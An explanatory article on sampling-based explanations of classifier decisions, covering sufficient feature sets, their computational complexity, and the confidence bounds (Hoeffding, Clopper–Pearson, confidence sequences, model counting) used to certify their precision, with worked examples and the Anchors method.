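# Sampling-based explanations with statistical confidence guarantees

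## Feature sets that fix a model's output, and the cost of proving it

Sampling-based explanations with statistical confidence guarantees explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Each explanation identifies a few parts of the input and estimates how often the model returns the same output when those parts stay fixed and the rest changes at random. A second figure gives the risk that the random trials were misleading. The approach grew out of formal explainability, a field that treats an explanation as a mathematical statement about what the model does. Researchers in this field would rather prove the statement, but they mostly can't for neural networks, so they use sampling instead.

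A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a bank's model might return "approve" or "refuse", and an image model might return a digit from 0 to 9. A feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. Given an input and a chosen set of its features, a completion is any input that keeps the chosen features at their original values and gives the others any values. The chosen features form a sufficient set if every completion gets the same output as the original input, which means their values alone determine the output. The set of all features is always sufficient but useless as an explanation, so the goal is to find small sufficient sets.

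The precision of a feature set is the probability that a randomly drawn completion gets the same output as the original input. With f for the classifier, x for the input, S for the set and z for the random completion:

prec(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ]

S is a τ-sufficient set if prec(S) ≥ τ, for some threshold τ such as 0.95. This precision is a probability that depends on how the free features are sampled, so it is defined only for a given sampling distribution. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) states the definition for features of any type and for any distribution, but much of the theory assumes that the free features are independent and uniformly distributed.

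Both notions have several names. A sufficient set is also called a sufficient reason, an abductive explanation or, in logic, an implicant. Some authors use "abductive explanation" only for sets with no surplus features and add the word "weak" when they allow surplus. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) calls a τ-sufficient set a δ-relevant set, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls it a weak probabilistic abductive explanation. Others write "δ-sufficient reason". The best-known name is probably "anchor", from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which also uses the word "precision". Anchors are slightly more general because a condition can be a range, such as a credit score of at most 649, instead of an exact value.

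### A classifier small enough to check by hand

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with five binary features, whose weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1. The model outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Its weighted sum is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the output is 1.

If we fix features 1, 3 and 4, they contribute 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 to the score. Feature 2 can add 1 and feature 5 can subtract 1, so the four completions score 7, 8, 6 and 7. All four reach the threshold, so {1, 3, 4} is a sufficient set.

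Now release feature 4 as well, which leaves {1, 3} and eight completions.

| Feature 2 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Seven of the eight completions keep the output, and only (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) changes it. Under uniform sampling, the precision of {1, 3} is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, so the set is τ-sufficient for τ = 0.85 but not for τ = 0.9. The next-best pair, {1, 4}, has precision 5/8. No pair is sufficient, so no sufficient set is smaller than {1, 3, 4}.

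Adding a feature to a set can lower the set's precision, but it never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Feature 1 alone has precision 1/2, while {1, 2} has only 3/8, because holding feature 2 at 0, its value in this input, works against the output.

### What a proof has to rule out

In a linear model, we can find the worst completion without a table. Each free feature pushes the sum in a known direction, so we give each one its most damaging value, which here is 0 for features 2 and 4 and 1 for feature 5. Computing that one sum shows whether any completion changes the output, and the same method works with a million features.

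In a neural network, a feature value that helps in one context can hurt in another, so the worst way to fill in the free features may be any combination of values. A hundred free binary features have about 10^30 combinations. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that checking whether a given set of features is sufficient to fix the output is coNP-complete for neural networks. A problem belongs to coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, that proof is a single combination of free feature values that changes the output. A "yes" answer has no such proof in general, because it has to exclude every counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in coNP, and no known method for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

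Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. Barceló and colleagues show that it is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. NP, the counterpart of coNP, contains the problems whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs, and Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step. The task is to decide whether some set of at most k features fixes the output for all completions. Even someone who guessed the right set would still have to solve a coNP problem to confirm it. For linear models, both finding the smallest set and confirming that a set is sufficient take only polynomial time.

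Worst-case theory can overstate how much computation a proof needs, so measurements matter. Exact verifiers for neural networks mostly deal with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is linear and easy to handle. A verifier first computes rough bounds on the output over all the allowed completions. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it picks a unit whose state is still unknown, treats the two cases separately, and continues splitting. To build a sufficient set, the usual procedure starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, querying the verifier each time. It frees a feature only if the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

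De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, timed a fast version of this on an image network with about 230,000 ReLU units, with a limit of 60 seconds per question to the verifier. Explaining a handwritten digit from MNIST took about four hours on average, and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 took more than seven. (The averages cover only three images each.) The sets for the digits contained 452 of the 784 pixels, but the verifier had not found a counterexample for any of the 452. They were included because the verifier reached its time limit, and some of them may not matter at all. When De Palma and colleagues changed the definition to separate undecided pixels from proven ones, the time fell to about 74 minutes and the verifier found counterexamples for about 207 pixels.

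These conditions were also favourable, because the network came from research on training models for provable robustness and the free pixels could move by at most a quarter of the brightness scale. The definition of a sufficient set above is stricter. It lets the free pixels take any value, so the smallest set would be at least as large.

Provable explanations are becoming faster to compute. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) replace the exact verifier with conservative bounds that take less computation. The resulting feature sets are still provably sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels, and computing one takes under six seconds on a small convolutional MNIST network. An annual competition also ranks verifiers on scalability and speed; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its seventh edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition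 (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But even *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), which drastically reduces the number of verifier calls for one specially structured kind of network, acknowledges that such calls do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### Why settle for a probability

Probabilistic sets are used because exact sets take a lot of computation to prove and are often too large to read. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological findings that people hold about seven items in short-term memory and can reason about only four or five interacting ones. They give the example of a loan approval whose exact explanation has six conditions, including account age, citizenship and time in employment. Of the applicants who meet just two of the six, on income and the ratio of debt to income, 98% might get the same decision, and most people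 would prefer that shorter explanation. Provable sets for images are much larger. On two small MNIST networks, the sets found by Boumazouza and colleagues average about 114 and 224 pixels, even though the remaining pixels could change by only 5% of the brightness scale.

Wäldchen and colleagues explain why sufficient sets for images are so large. An attacker can often change a classifier's output by altering one small region with an adversarial patch. A sufficient set has to block every such patch, so it must cover much of the picture, however big the object is. The exact set's large size is unwelcome, but it accurately reflects the model. A τ-sufficient set is smaller because it can ignore completions containing such patches, provided that they are rare under the sampling distribution.

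A second example from Subercaseaux and colleagues shows how much smaller an explanation can be if it only has to hold with high probability. A linear model has 1,000 binary features, the first with weight 1,000 and the others with weight 1, and a threshold of 1,250. The input is all ones. Any sufficient set must include the first feature and at least 250 of the others, for a minimum of 251. Yet the first feature alone has precision above 0.999999, meaning that fewer than one in a million random draws of the other features change the output. This is because random values for the other 999 features add about 500 on average and almost never less than 250. A failure is still easy to construct by setting those features to zero.

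The relaxation does not by itself reduce the computation required. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the completions with a given output is #P-complete, even for linear models, for which checking sufficiency takes one addition. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Computing a precision exactly can therefore be harder than checking whether it is 1, and finding the smallest τ-sufficient set is harder still.

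Checking a feature set becomes practical if we also accept an estimate of its precision. The estimate comes from drawing completions at random, running the model on each, and taking the share that keep the output. This needs no access to the model's inner workings, and the number of draws does not grow with the number of possible completions. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that such a test has difficulty only when the true precision is very close to τ. Barceló and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the count for neural networks to within a small percentage of its true value. Sampling avoids this limit because its error is absolute, for instance plus or minus 0.01, but an estimate with that error cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from zero.

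*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) recommends sampling when a precision of 90% to 97% is enough, and reports that the method scales to any classifier. For precisions around 99%, the paper uses approximate model counting, which encodes the model as a logical formula and estimates how many assignments satisfy it.

Izza and colleagues object to explainers that treat the model as a black box, including anchors. They cite findings that the same explanation can fit both an approved loan application and a declined one, and they want such methods kept out of high-risk settings. They instead compute precision exactly for decision trees and other models simple enough to allow it. Their objection is fair when someone presents an anchor as a sufficient set. It is weaker when the explanation states a precision below 1, which already implies exceptions, although the stated precision may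 be wrong.

### Two numbers in every certificate

An estimate from random draws can be wrong by bad luck, so a statistical certificate has to carry two numbers. The threshold τ concerns the model: at least this share of completions keep the output. The confidence level 1−α concerns the sampling: this is the probability, over the random draws, that the procedure ends with a true statement. Ribeiro and colleagues put both into one requirement, which with α for the allowed chance of error reads

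Pr[ prec(S) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − α

The set {1, 3} from the five-feature model illustrates the difference between a set's precision and an auditor's confidence in certifying it. The set's precision is 0.875, since one of its eight completions changes the output. Suppose an auditor requires a precision of at least τ = 0.9 and certifies the set if ten random completions all keep the output. The set should fail, but ten draws all miss the bad completion with probability (7/8)^10, or about 0.26, so the auditor wrongly certifies it roughly one time in four. With fifty draws, the chance drops to about one in 800. The extra forty draws make the auditor's verdict more reliable but don't change the set's precision.

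High confidence does not make up for low precision. A certificate of precision at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence is almost certainly true, but it allows the output to change on up to a tenth of all completions. A certificate of precision at least 0.999 with 90% confidence allows changes on at most one completion in a thousand, but the procedure that issues it may be wrong one time in ten. The two quantities are easy to confuse because papers use δ for both. Wäldchen et al. and Subercaseaux et al. use it for the precision threshold, which should be close to 1, while Ribeiro et al. use it for the chance of a false certificate, which should be close to 0.

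## Estimating sufficiency from random samples

To certify a feature set, an auditor draws N random completions and counts the agreements, the completions that keep the original output. The share of agreements estimates the precision. The auditor then has to turn the count into a bound on the precision that holds at the stated confidence level.

For the set {1, 3} in the five-feature model, a program tosses a fair coin for each of features 2, 4 and 5 and checks whether the weighted sum reaches 5. If 650 of 738 draws agree, the estimate is 0.881, close to the true precision of 0.875. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* follows the same steps for random forests, which take a majority vote over many decision trees.

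Each draw is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "agree" with probability prec(S). The mathematics of coin tosses applies only if the draws are independent, all come from the same distribution, and play no part in choosing S or deciding when to stop. The auditor can meet these conditions almost exactly because a computer program makes the draws, whereas they are hard to meet in surveys and clinical trials.

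### Three bounds on the same unknown number

The most widely used bound on the gap between the estimate and the precision comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Write p for the precision, score each draw 1 for an agreement and 0 for a failure, and let D be the total of the N scores minus Np. The estimate is too high by ε or more exactly when D ≥ Nε. For any positive number s, this is the same as e^(sD) ≥ e^(sNε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its average divided by c, so

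Pr[ D ≥ Nε ] ≤ E[ e^(sD) ] / e^(sNε)

where E stands for the average. Since the draws are independent, E[e^(sD)] splits into a product of N factors, one per draw. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), because a score lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most e^(Ns²/8 − sNε). Choosing s = 4ε makes this as small as possible and leaves e^(−2Nε²).

The estimate can also be too low, and the same bound applies, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The auditor wants this to be no more than α, which requires

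N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, a tolerance of 0.05 requires 738 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 requires 18,445. In the example, 650 agreements in 738 draws put the precision between 0.831 and 0.931. Subercaseaux and colleagues also use this formula. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a different probability, the chance that the output stays the same when a few random features are added to those in the explanation.

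Hoeffding's formula is wasteful when every draw agrees. Suppose the true failure rate is more than ε. Each draw then agrees with probability less than 1 − ε, and all N agree with probability less than (1 − ε)^N. An auditor who certifies a failure rate of at most ε only after N agreements in a row is therefore wrong with probability at most α, provided that (1 − ε)^N ≤ α. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε)

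Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε requires 299 samples without a failure for ε = 0.01 and 2,995 for ε = 0.001. In general, if N samples contain no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/N at the same confidence level.

| ε | Hoeffding, 95% | Hoeffding, 99.9% | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,521 | 59 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 | 299 | 688 |
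| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 3,800,452 | 2,995 | 6,905 |

The two formulas use ε slightly differently. In Hoeffding's formula, it is the largest error of the estimate in either direction, and in the zero-failure formula, it is the largest failure rate that the certificate allows. In both, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number of samples. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of samples by a hundred under Hoeffding's formula and by ten under the zero-failure formula.

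A single failure makes the zero-failure bound unusable, so an auditor who expects some failures has to plan for more draws. Certifying a precision of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence takes 473 draws if the plan allows one failure, 628 if it allows two and 773 if it allows three. The auditor has to choose the plan before drawing. Someone who draws 299 completions, sees one failure and only then extends the run to 473 has given the set two chances to pass. A set with a failure rate of just over 1% passes this combined test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

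The numbers for one, two and three failures come from the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1934, which works for any count. After f failures in N draws, the auditor looks for the largest failure rate that could still plausibly have produced so few. That is the rate q at which

Pr[ at most f failures in N draws ] = α

and the lower bound on the precision is 1 − q. With f = 0 the left-hand side is (1 − q)^N, so the zero-failure bound is a special case. For other counts there is no such short formula, but statistical software finds q in an instant, because it is a percentile of a standard curve called the beta distribution. The usual name for the bound is "exact", since it uses the true distribution of the count and no approximation to it.

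With 1,000 samples and three failures, the share of agreements is 0.997. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's one-sided lower bound is about 0.958 and Clopper–Pearson's is about 0.992. One-sided means that the whole 5% risk goes to overstating the precision, so Hoeffding's formula uses ln(1/α) instead of ln(2/α). Under Hoeffding's bound, the set might change its output on up to about one completion in 24, compared with one in 130 under Clopper–Pearson's. Hoeffding's bound is much weaker because its margin has to be wide enough for every possible precision, including 0.5, where the share of agreements varies most from run to run. At a precision of 0.997, the typical variation over 1,000 draws is about 0.002, roughly a ninth of that at 0.5. With the same share of failures, Hoeffding's bound would need about 60,000 samples to reach 0.992.

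### Why not the textbook formula

Most introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval. It takes the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, which for a share p̂ is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/N. With three failures in 1,000 draws, it gives a lower bound of about 0.994, slightly higher than Clopper–Pearson's. But if every draw agrees, the estimated standard error is zero and the lower bound on precision is exactly 1.

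Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Wald interval performs poorly for proportions near 0 and 1, and a good explanation has precision near 1. For an event with a true rate of 0.005, the probability that a nominal 95% interval contains that rate rises to 94.5% at 591 draws, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 draws, the interval from a run with exactly one event is just too narrow to include 0.005, and about 15% of runs have exactly one event. An auditor who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which sample sizes to avoid.

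Brown and colleagues don't recommend Clopper–Pearson either. They call it "wastefully conservative" because its real success rate is often well above the stated one and its intervals are wider than necessary. They prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate rate and has an average success rate close to the stated one. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) acknowledges that exact intervals are wide, but notes that their success rate never falls below the stated level.

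For a certificate, the Clopper–Pearson interval's guaranteed coverage seems worth the extra width. Even Brown and colleagues make an exception for users who insist on this guarantee. The Wilson interval performs better on average over all possible precisions, but an auditor has one particular set to certify. After 1,000 draws with no failures, the one-sided Wilson bound puts the failure rate at no more than 0.27%, compared with 0.30% for Clopper–Pearson. However, a set with a failure rate just above 0.27% produces no failures in 1,000 draws 6.7% of the time, which exceeds the stated 5% risk. The discrepancy is small, but avoiding it takes little extra computation when each additional sample requires only one more run of the model.

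### Why the number of features drops out

None of these formulas contains the number of features or the size of the model. Jin and colleagues explain that this is because the auditor is estimating a single number. Each draw yields one bit, agree or fail, however complicated the model is. Similarly, in an opinion poll, a random sample of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. With a tolerance of 0.05, the five-feature model and the earlier model with 1,000 features both need 738 draws, although each draw takes longer with a larger model.

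Computing the precision exactly is #P-hard even for linear models, but this doesn't rule out estimating it by sampling. With m free binary features, the precision is a whole number of completions divided by 2^m, so computing it exactly requires distinguishing values that differ by 1/2^m. Subercaseaux and colleagues attribute the hardness to this need for errors that shrink exponentially with the number of features. Sampling is impractical at that accuracy: with 100 free features, distinguishing neighbouring values would take about 10^61 draws by Hoeffding's formula, so it would be quicker to check all of the roughly 10^30 completions.

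An auditor who insists on a sharp threshold may still face some difficulty, because the true precision may be very close to it. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that such a small difference rarely matters. A bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would hardly object to one that holds for 94.9997%. Their method for linear models therefore picks its threshold at random from a narrow range around the requested one, and is unlikely to pick one so close to a relevant precision that sampling can't decide between them. The difference may matter more to the bank, since overstating the precision could lead to legal trouble. For that case, Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest moving the range up so that its lower end is the required threshold.

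### What the 95% refers to

The precision of a set is fixed, but the draws and the bound computed from them vary between runs. A confidence level of 95% means that if the auditor repeated the procedure many times with fresh draws, at least 95% of the resulting certificates would be correct. It does not mean that a particular certificate, once computed, has a 95% chance of being correct.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this misreading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. They illustrate it with a procedure that takes two measurements of an unknown average. It returns an interval containing every number if the first measurement is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the average half the time, so this is a 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who sees the result knows for certain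 whether the interval contains the average. Morey and colleagues note that Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, had already explicitly rejected the misreading. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds it in every group that researchers have studied, including experienced and well-educated people.

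The share of certificates that are false can be much larger than the procedure's error rate. Suppose an auditor tests 100 feature sets and certifies a precision of at least 0.99 for each set that produces 299 agreements in a row. Five of the sets are fully sufficient and always pass. The other 95 have a precision just below 0.99, and each passes with a probability of about 5%, so on average 4.75 of them pass as well. The procedure meets its guarantee because, on average, it wrongly certifies fewer than five of the 100 sets, but nearly half of the certificates it issues are false. This can easily happen when a search tries many poor candidates and keeps whatever passes.

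To say how likely a particular certificate is to be true, the auditor needs a prior distribution, which is an assumption, made before sampling, about how common each level of precision is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes this point about confidence intervals in general. If all precisions from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, 299 agreements in a row give a probability of about 95% that the precision is at least 0.99. For the auditor with the 100 sets, the same 299 agreements give a probability of only about 51%. The samples are identical, so the auditor can't tell from the number of draws and failures which probability is right.

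Papers on explanations sometimes word their guarantees in a way that makes it easy to mistake a claim about the procedure for the probability that a set is good once it has passed. Jin and colleagues' zero-failure theorem says roughly that if all the sampled outputs agree, then with probability at least 1 − α the failure rate is at most ε. Their proof is sound, but it bounds the probability of seeing N agreements when the failure rate is above ε, so it supports only the claim about the procedure. In the requirement from *Anchors* that Pr[prec(S) ≥ τ] ≥ 1 − α, the probability comes from the random search that produces S, which could return a different set on another run. The precision of any given set is a fixed number.

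### One failure refutes, but agreements never prove

Sampling can refute exact sufficiency but not prove it. A single completion that changes the output is enough to refute it, and anyone can check that completion by running the model, so the refutation needs no confidence level. For {1, 3}, only one completion changes the output, and random sampling takes eight draws on average to find it.

No number of agreements proves that a set is sufficient, unless the auditor has tested every completion. If a set leaves 100 binary features free and exactly one completion changes the output, a billion random draws will find it with a probability of about 10^−21. Jin and colleagues present their zero-failure theorem as a way to certify "hard" stability, under which no allowed addition of features may change the output. However, the theorem only gives an upper limit on the share of additions that do.

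When the claim is that precision is at least τ, with τ below 1, the auditor can neither confirm nor refute it with certainty from random samples. Three failures in 1,000 draws rule out exact sufficiency but are easily consistent with a precision of at least 0.99. To reject a threshold, the auditor needs an upper bound on the precision, which the Clopper–Pearson method also supplies. Here that bound is about 0.9992, so the auditor can reject a threshold of 0.9995 at 95% confidence. A threshold of 0.995 lies between the lower bound of 0.992 and the upper bound, so the auditor can only report that 1,000 draws were too few to decide.

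### Counting solutions instead of drawing samples

Approximate model counting is another way to estimate this precision. The auditor writes the model as a logical formula and adds the conditions that the fixed features keep their values and the output stays the same. Each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to a completion that leaves the output unchanged. Dividing the number of these assignments by the total number of completions gives the precision under uniform sampling.

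Listing 2^60 assignments one at a time is infeasible. The program ApproxMC, introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), lists only a small random portion and scales up the count. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the current version works. The counter picks a random subset of the variables and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of ones among them must be even or odd. Each solution of the formula meets this requirement with probability 1/2, and any two solutions meet it independently, so it removes about half of them. The counter adds more of these parity constraints until a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a formula, can list all the remaining solutions. If 14 constraints leave 61 solutions, the estimate is 61 × 2^14, or about a million.

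A single estimate of this kind may be far off, so the counter repeats the process with fresh constraints and takes the median. The median can be badly wrong only if at least half of the estimates are, which becomes very unlikely as the number of repetitions grows. The 2013 version made 207 estimates for 95% confidence.

The resulting guarantee is multiplicative. With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* calls this stronger than the additive guarantee of sampling and uses it for explanations with a threshold of 0.99. But the improvement is slight when counting agreeing completions, as the paper does. If the precision is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the multiplicative range is 0.980 to 0.9999, and the additive range is 0.98 to 1.

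The auditor gains this advantage by counting the failures. Suppose that one completion in a billion changes the output. An estimate with an additive tolerance of 0.01 can't distinguish that rate from zero, but a count that is correct to within a factor of 1.1 puts it between 0.9 and 1.1 in a billion. If no completion changes the output, the counter's first step proves that the set is sufficient. In that step, before adding any constraints, the counter uses the solver to list solutions up to a fixed limit, and the solver establishes that there are none.

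The counter's extra power requires more computation. A sampler runs the model once per draw, whereas each step of the counter poses a logical problem that may take exponential time. The number of solver calls grows with the logarithm of the number of variables in the version that Tan and colleagues describe, and in direct proportion to the number of variables in the version covered by *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018). A tighter tolerance also adds work to each round, because the solver may have to list up to about 72 solutions for ε = 0.8, about 1,300 for ε = 0.1 and more than 100,000 for ε = 0.01. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* reports that ApproxMC handles formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, but that long parity constraints slow the solver considerably. Shorter constraints are easier to solve, but the algorithms that use them lose the (1 + ε) guarantee.

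The auditor must also be able to write the model as a formula of manageable size. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* does this for two kinds of model. In a random forest, each path through a tree becomes a logical implication, and the majority vote becomes a condition on a sum. In a binarized neural network, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, each neuron becomes a condition that a sum reaches a threshold. Sampling works for any model the auditor can run.

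The paper's running times suggest that sampling is much faster than counting. With sampling, the average time to explain a random forest ranged from 0.13 to 6.6 seconds across 17 datasets. With counting, the average time to explain a binarized network that tells two handwritten digits apart ranged from 28 to 345 seconds, and 11 of 100 attempts on the digits 0 and 8 timed out. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The threshold of 0.99 did not by itself require counting, since 2,000 draws with ten failures certify a precision of 0.991 under a Clopper–Pearson bound.

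Every confidence level mentioned so far also depends on correct software and properly random bits. To remove part of that dependence for ApproxMC, Tan and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that the algorithm meets its guarantee and built a checker that verifies the solver's critical answers in each run. Given the same time and memory as the counter, the checker fully certified 84.7% of the instances for which the counter had produced a certificate. They also found a bug in the solver's handling of parity constraints, an infinite loop that certain random seeds could trigger, and a slight bias in the random bits, none of which users had reported. Of these, the bias is the most relevant to a plain sampler, whose stated confidence also assumes fair draws. Even the new checker has to assume that its random bits are properly random.

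## Searching for a sufficient set while keeping the confidence level

The bounds described so far hold for a feature set that the auditor chose before drawing any completions. But explanation programs usually test many sets and keep one that scored well, and they often stop drawing completions as soon as the result looks good enough. Either selecting the set this way or stopping early can make a 95% bound fail much more than 5% of the time.

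### The luckiest of a thousand sets

Suppose a program tests 1,000 feature sets on 300 random completions each, and every set has a true precision of 0.94. The auditor requires at least 0.95, so all of them should be rejected. A typical set produces about 18 disagreements in 300 draws, but the set with the fewest usually has only six or seven. With six, its share of agreements is 0.98 and its Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.961 at 95% confidence, so the program falsely certifies that the set meets the requirement.

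The test works well for a single set. With 300 draws, the lower bound reaches 0.95 if there are at most eight failures, and a set with precision 0.94 meets that limit only 0.59% of the time. But if we test 1,000 such sets with separate draws, about six pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.7%.

One repair, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide α by the number of candidates. The probability that at least one of 1,000 bounds is false is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, so if each is 0.05/1,000, the total is at most 0.05. This holds even if the tests share draws. The lower bound for the set with six failures then falls to 0.928, which is correct. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends the correction to researchers who scan many parts of a neural network and report the best-looking one. Those who skip it should at least state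 that their intervals are optimistic.

The other repair is to use the first 300 draws only to choose a set, and then to draw 300 new completions for that set. The ordinary 95% bound applies to the new draws because they did not influence the choice.

| Test | Failures allowed in 300 | Chance of a false certificate | Chance that a set with precision 0.98 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000, uncorrected | 8 | 99.7% | 85% |
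| Best of 1,000, α/1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 6% |
| Fresh sample for the winner | 8 | 0.6% | 85% |

The last column gives the chance for one good set on one test. The corrected test rejects most good sets at this sample size, so it needs more draws. The increase is moderate. Certifying a precision of 0.95 when no draw fails takes 194 draws with α/1,000, compared with 59 for a single test. However, the program must make those 194 draws for every candidate, whereas a fresh sample adds draws for only one set. If the winner fails the fresh test and the auditor then tests the runner-up, α has to cover both tests.

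A search usually chooses each test based on earlier results, so a different sample could have led it to test different sets. If all the tests share one sample, the allowed error probability must be divided by the number of sets the search could have reached, not just the number it tested. With 60 features and at most five in a set, that is about six million. If the program draws new completions for each test, it only has to divide by the largest number of tests it can make, because each set is fixed before the sample used to test it is drawn.

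### Stopping when the bound is met

Extending a run after a failure gives a bad set a second chance to pass, and sampling until the bound is high enough gives it many chances. Suppose the auditor allows up to 300 draws, recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound after each one, and stops as soon as the bound reaches 0.95. A set with precision just below 0.95 passes if it has no failures in the first 59 draws, at most one in the first 93, at most two in the first 124, and so on. Each of these tests has an error rate of just under 5%, but together they let the set pass about 15% of the time. With no limit on the number of draws, the probability of passing approaches 1 as the true precision approaches 0.95 from below.

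If the auditor plans ten looks in advance, giving each look α/10 is enough. For unlimited looks, Asiaee describes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1−α. The simplest version gives the interval after n draws an error probability of

α_n = 6α / (π²n²)

The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so these probabilities add up to α however long the sampling lasts. Hoeffding's formula with α_n in place of α gives the interval's width. After 300 draws, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.161, compared with 0.078 for a sample size fixed in advance.

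Imaginary bets give a tighter confidence sequence. For each possible value m of the precision, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each draw at odds that would be fair if m were the true value. If m is the true value, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit, and the chance that the actual wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check at any time and rule out every m whose gambler has reached 1/α.

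Asiaee compared the two sequences on tests of whether a simplified network gives the same answers as the original when random internal signals change. The share of draws on which the networks agree is statistically the same kind of quantity as precision. When the networks were identical, so that every draw agreed, certifying at least 95% agreement took 4,172 draws with the Hoeffding sequence and 125 with the betting one. A single test planned in advance would need 59, so being able to check at any time about doubles the number of draws here. Asiaee also simulated an auditor who checked after every ten draws, with 500 runs for each setting. Both kinds of interval contained the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level required.

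### How Anchors grows a rule

Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds its explanation from an empty rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an earlier version of the idea, which adds one condition at a time and uses Hoeffding bounds on differences in precision to decide which condition is best. Anchors grows a rule in the same way but allocates its samples more carefully.

For example, a sentiment model labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. The search starts with the empty rule, which applies to every sentence. It then forms one candidate rule for each word, requiring that word to be present, and estimates how often the model labels random sentences containing that word as positive. It keeps the best candidate, tries adding each remaining word to it, and continues until the rule is precise enough. Here it ends with {"not", "bad"}.

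Giving every candidate the same number of samples would waste most of them on hopeless rules. Ribeiro and colleagues instead treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is an arm, each pull is one random completion, and the payout is 1 if the completion keeps the output. An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which arms to pull:

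1. Compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision.
2. Find the candidate with the highest estimate and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound.
3. Draw one more completion for each of these two and update their bounds.
4. Stop when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than ε.

"KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With estimate p̂ after N draws, the interval contains every precision p for which

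N · [ p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) ] ≤ β

where β is larger for higher confidence. If all N draws agree and β = ln(1/α), the lower bound is α^(1/N), which is the zero-failure bound from the previous section. Like Clopper–Pearson's, this interval suits good explanations much better than Hoeffding's.

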